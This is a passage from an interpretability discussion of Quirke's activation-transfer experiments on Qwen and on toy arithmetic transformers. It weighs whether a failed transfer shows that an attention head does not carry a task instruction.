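In the first control, Quirke gave Qwen a prompt that left the task unstated and added a vector known to represent the task. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect. So the method can supply a missing instruction in Qwen, but this control doesn't show that it can override an existing one, which the main experiment required.

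In the second control, which did involve overriding, Quirke trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract modulo 10. One copy developed a compact signal for the operation, and injecting that signal raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. The other two copies had no such strong signal, so they provided no test of the method. The success also involved a direction in the residual stream of a toy model, whereas the failures involved attention heads in large models.

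Quirke extended the test to two-step problems, such as (a + b) × c, in Qwen. A probe could easily read whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Injecting the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true rate is unlikely to exceed 10.9%. But one of the two directions hardly affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

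Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full transfer test, each family had only 25 prompts, and most of the transfer figures have no confidence intervals. Quirke therefore concludes that necessity, readability, rescue and transfer are separate kinds of evidence, and doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable signal.

### Whether transfer is too strict a test

The argument for requiring transfer is that researchers who say a head "selects addition" are making a claim about the content of its activity. That content should have the same effect in another prompt that the model processes in the same way. Some internal states meet this standard, including the task vector in Quirke's first control.

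The case against is that the definition of a mechanism doesn't require each part to work elsewhere. A subtraction prompt states its operation in words that many heads can use. If one head then receives activity from an addition prompt, the others still indicate subtraction and may outweigh it. Quirke's task vector, which worked only when the prompt left the task open, fits this account. So does *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, which, according to Quirke, found that the heads with causal effects on a task were largely different from those that represented it the same way across contexts.

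Some heads in Quirke's experiment may have had no effect because other components outweighed them. That doesn't explain the clock-time head, whose activity changed the model's preferences a great deal, but by at least as much when it came from a prompt with the same operation. An unfamiliar context is also an unlikely explanation, since Quirke matched the prompts for wording, answer format and candidate answers.

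A failed transfer is therefore good evidence against the claim that a head carries a self-contained instruction, provided that the test could have detected one. It is weak evidence against the more modest claim that the head is part of a mechanism and works only together with other heads. To support the modest claim, a researcher could transfer the outputs of all the heads that distinguish addition from subtraction at once, between closely matched prompts. If the model then gives the predicted sum, the group carries the operation even though no single head does.

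Successful transfer isn't enough to establish a mechanism either. In the aphasia study, adding the direction for a type of aphasia to an intact model produced that type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while lesions aimed at the same types in the same models did so in 1 of 139. The directions therefore work in more than one context. But the experimenters made them by comparing patients' transcripts with those of healthy speakers, and adding them to a model doesn't show that the model uses them when it produces ordinary speech.
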